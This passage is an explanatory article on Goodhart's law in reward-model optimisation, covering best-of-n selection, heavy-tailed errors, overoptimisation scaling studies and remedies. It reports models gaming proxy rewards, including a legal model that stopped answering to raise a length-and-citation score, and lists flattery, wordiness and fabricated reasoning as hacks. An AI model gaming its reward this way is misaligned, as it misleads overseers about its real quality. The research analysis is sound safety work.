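The remaining step is to find the expected best score. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives 5.015 as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 standard normal draws, so by symmetry the expected highest draw is about 2.51. For 10,000 draws, a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.85. Multiplying the expected highest draw by 1.41 gives the winner's expected proxy score, and halving that gives its expected true value.

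| Number of drafts | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value | True value of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The score overstates the winner's quality by 1.8 points with 100 drafts and 2.7 with 10,000, but the council still gets better replies by choosing from more drafts. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between proxy and true value shrinks towards zero, but the expected true value keeps rising. The expected true value would also rise if the error were related to the true value, provided that the two were jointly normal and the proxy was positively correlated with the true value.

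### When errors are occasionally enormous

Bell curves almost never produce extreme values, but *heavy-tailed* distributions produce them much more often, and a single one can outweigh all the other values combined.

Suppose the council's reward model has a flaw, perhaps triggered by an odd phrase, that gives one draft in 1,000 a bonus of between 20 and 2,000 points. An unaffected draft has no realistic chance of beating an affected one, and if several drafts are affected, the one with the largest bonus wins. The table gives the winner's expected true value in three situations.

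| Number of drafts | Chance that at least one is affected | No flaw | Flaw unrelated to quality | Affected drafts average −2 in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.3 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.7 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

If the flaw is unrelated to quality, a search through 10,000 drafts finds a reply no better than one picked at random. If the flaw mostly affects bad drafts, the search finds a reply worse than a random one. In either case, a council that tried only 10 drafts would hardly notice the problem.

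*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of these results for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, selecting ever higher scores eventually brings the expected true value back to the average. If the error is light-tailed enough, the expected true value can instead rise without limit.

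El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, which is to select no smaller a share of candidates than

√(1 ÷ *ρ*² − 1),

where *ρ* is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. A correlation of 0.9 looks excellent, but by this rule it justifies taking only about the top half. A correlation of 0.99 justifies taking the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% needs 0.99995. A reward model's ordinary accuracy can therefore be high without making extreme selection safe.

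Selection can also do harm when the size of the errors depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, yet selection drives the true value down without limit because the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, so selection pushes the true value to its minimum. They find that a lighter tail makes this decline faster, so the weight of the tail is not enough to predict harm when error and quality are related.

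Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The researchers also think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

### The gold-standard experiment of 2022

To see a reward model fail, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of answers, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI, used a model in place of human judges. Their "gold" model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), whose scores they treated as the truth.

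The gold model scored pairs of answers written by a GPT-3 language model and always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. Proxy scores kept rising, while gold scores rose at first and later fell, a pattern the researchers call *overoptimisation*.

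They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which shows how far the optimised model has moved from the starting one. For each answer the new model gives, take the logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, then average over its answers. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is approximately

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*,

which is 3.6 for 100 answers and 8.2 for 10,000. With *d* as the square root of KL, the gold scores fitted two curves:

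best-of-n: gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*),

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × log *d*).

Here *α* describes the early gain and *β* how quickly the gain turns into loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, for instance, the peak would come at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and sampling more answers than that would give worse results. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

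The bell-curve example fits the same formula with *β* = 0. Its true values are 1.8 and 2.7 at distances of 1.9 and 2.9, so the gain is nearly proportional to *d*. Gao and colleagues similarly associate regressional failure with *α* in their own results. They expect extremal failure to account for most of *β*, because regressional failure with bell-curve errors could never make the gold score fall.

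Larger proxies had smaller values of *β* and reached higher peaks. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. A larger answering model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues expected the models of 2022 to be too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of them.

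The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the synthetic gold model, but people's recorded choices can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the gold standard had been a perfect model of the St George's panel, the panel's penalties for foreign names would have counted as correct. The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes because they are similar, so the effect on real human judgements could be larger than these curves imply.

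### More data, other methods and hidden failures

Developers can skip the reward model and train the answering model directly on recorded preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this doesn't avoid overoptimisation. The quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, following the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

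Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the largest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they chose among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores.

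Increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 brings a gain that, by this rule, would take about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat. The exact number is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy's results almost as well (99.0%) and would put it at 150 million. Either figure is far more than a council could collect from its staff. The rule also held reasonably well when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the choices. They have not yet tested it on human preferences.

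Optimising a proxy does not always produce the rise-and-fall curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that scored every answer exactly five points too high would still rank the answers perfectly, so optimising it could do no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of answer. The same paper cites a case in which one change to a prompt raised a model's score for the quality of its reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected wording, without making the model more precise at finding defects. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the optimisation to remove correct compliance rules.

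Optimising a learned reward model can also make one kind of failure more common while overall performance improves. *CriticHack* (2026) found this in experiments with robots and a visual reward model, measuring both task success and the failure directly from the simulator. Anyone watching only for a fall in overall performance would have missed the problem.

### The legal model that stopped answering

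In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. They scored its answers only on length and the number of citations and legal terms, not on whether they were correct. They wrote this proxy by hand rather than fitting it to human choices, but a reward model might learn something similar from files in which the better legal memos were longer and cited more cases.

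They compared the model before and after training on 320 questions from 16 tasks.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, as a share of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Almost all of the fall in accuracy came from missing answers, which counted as wrong. Accuracy among answered questions rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but this means little because the trained model answered only about 35 questions. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, with the trained model answering only five.

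Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention, and prove that never answering is an optimal policy under such a score if leaving out the answer doesn't lower the score. They also suggest that the limit of 256 tokens per response may have cut off the answer. The instructions put the answer at the end, the score rewarded responses longer than the limit allowed, and by the second half of training the average response was 250 tokens long. A test with a higher limit could distinguish the two explanations, but they leave it for future work. In either case the model was responding to the score, which was about −1.1 for a bare "Answer: Yes" and about 1.0 for the average response late in training.

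Two of their warning measures also failed. One was meant to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, so it was near its maximum for almost every response. The other checked whether case names had a plausible form. All 12 names the researchers extracted from the smaller set passed, including five mentions of "Boxx v. Long", which they suspect the model had memorised as a pattern.

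They propose rewarding correct answers, penalising missing ones, asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length. They did not test these changes, and the study covers one model and one training run.

### What the remedies do

One precaution is to stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often reduced true performance. Aouad and colleagues use their theory to recommend letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But the researchers in these experiments could tell when true performance peaked because they had the true scores. The legal model's accuracy on the 84 questions had fallen from 50% to 33% by step 45 of 476 while its proxy score was rising, so someone watching only the proxy would have continued training.

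Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. They argue partly that developers can't tell whether an error they haven't characterised is of a kind that causes serious harm. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that every proxy will break, since independent light-tailed errors don't cause such harm. An organisation can also check true quality while optimising the proxy, if it has a measure of quality that it isn't optimising.

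Developers commonly subtract a *KL penalty* from the score, so that the model gains less by moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It made the gold score settle sooner, but at any given distance from the starting point, the gold score was no higher than without a penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. The legal model's weak KL penalty did not prevent the collapse.

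Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty completely ineffective. In the council example, raising the share of flawed drafts from 0.1% to 1% would add about 9 points to the average score. The KL divergence would be only about 0.014, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 drafts, and ordinary replies would be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues searched one of the open reward models for such an exploit but found none that was worthwhile. Using their best input 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026, at a divergence of more than 13. They note that a limit on scores would rule out the extreme case, although a flawed draft at the limit could still score higher than a good one below it.

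Averaging several reward models, like averaging many judges' decisions, reduces only the errors they don't share. In the bell-curve example, averaging four proxies with independent errors would raise the true value of the top scorer out of 100 from 1.8 to 2.2. If half of each proxy's error variance were common to all four, it would rise only to 2.0. Proxies trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study of such groups of models whose title says they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

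Fresh judgements address extremal failure more directly, because staff compare the drafts that the optimised model now writes. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If developers divide a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

*d* × (*α* − *β* × log *d* + *β* × log *k*).

Suppose *α* is 0.4, *β* is 0.15 and *d* is 10. One reward model for the whole distance gives a gain of 0.5, two give 1.6 and four give 2.6. Each doubling of the number of reward models adds the same amount, so each additional round of judgements adds less than the one before. These figures come from the formula, not an experiment, and assume that *α* and *β* stay the same from round to round. The formula must also fail at some point, since otherwise enough rounds would produce an arbitrarily high score.

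Fresh judgements don't reduce regressional failure. They also can't correct a prejudice that the staff still have, because the same people would record the same preferences about the new drafts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a final check with adversarial prompts, safety tests and human judgements not used in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness, flattering agreement and fabricated reasoning as ways models raise a score without improving, so judges would need enough time to avoid being misled by them.

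### Why imitation applies less pressure

If the council trained its drafting model to imitate staff replies, a 3,000-word reply would count as an error, because no clerk ever wrote one. Training against a reward model does not keep replies close to past ones in this way. The drafting model generates its own replies, and training reinforces those that score well, however unusual they are.

Suppose the phrase that the council's reward model overrates appears in one staff reply in 1,000. A model that imitated the staff perfectly would use the phrase equally rarely, with little effect on anyone. But a search through 10,000 drafts for the highest-scoring reply would choose one containing the phrase almost every time. Franglen's method was closer to imitation, since nothing in it rewarded the St George's program for finding extreme new ways to reject people.

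This protection weakens when an organisation uses an imitating system to rank cases and takes only the top few. If a firm trains a model to predict which applicants its managers would hire, then interviews the five highest scorers out of 10,000, it selects on a proxy almost as strongly as a council that sends the best of 2,000 drafts.
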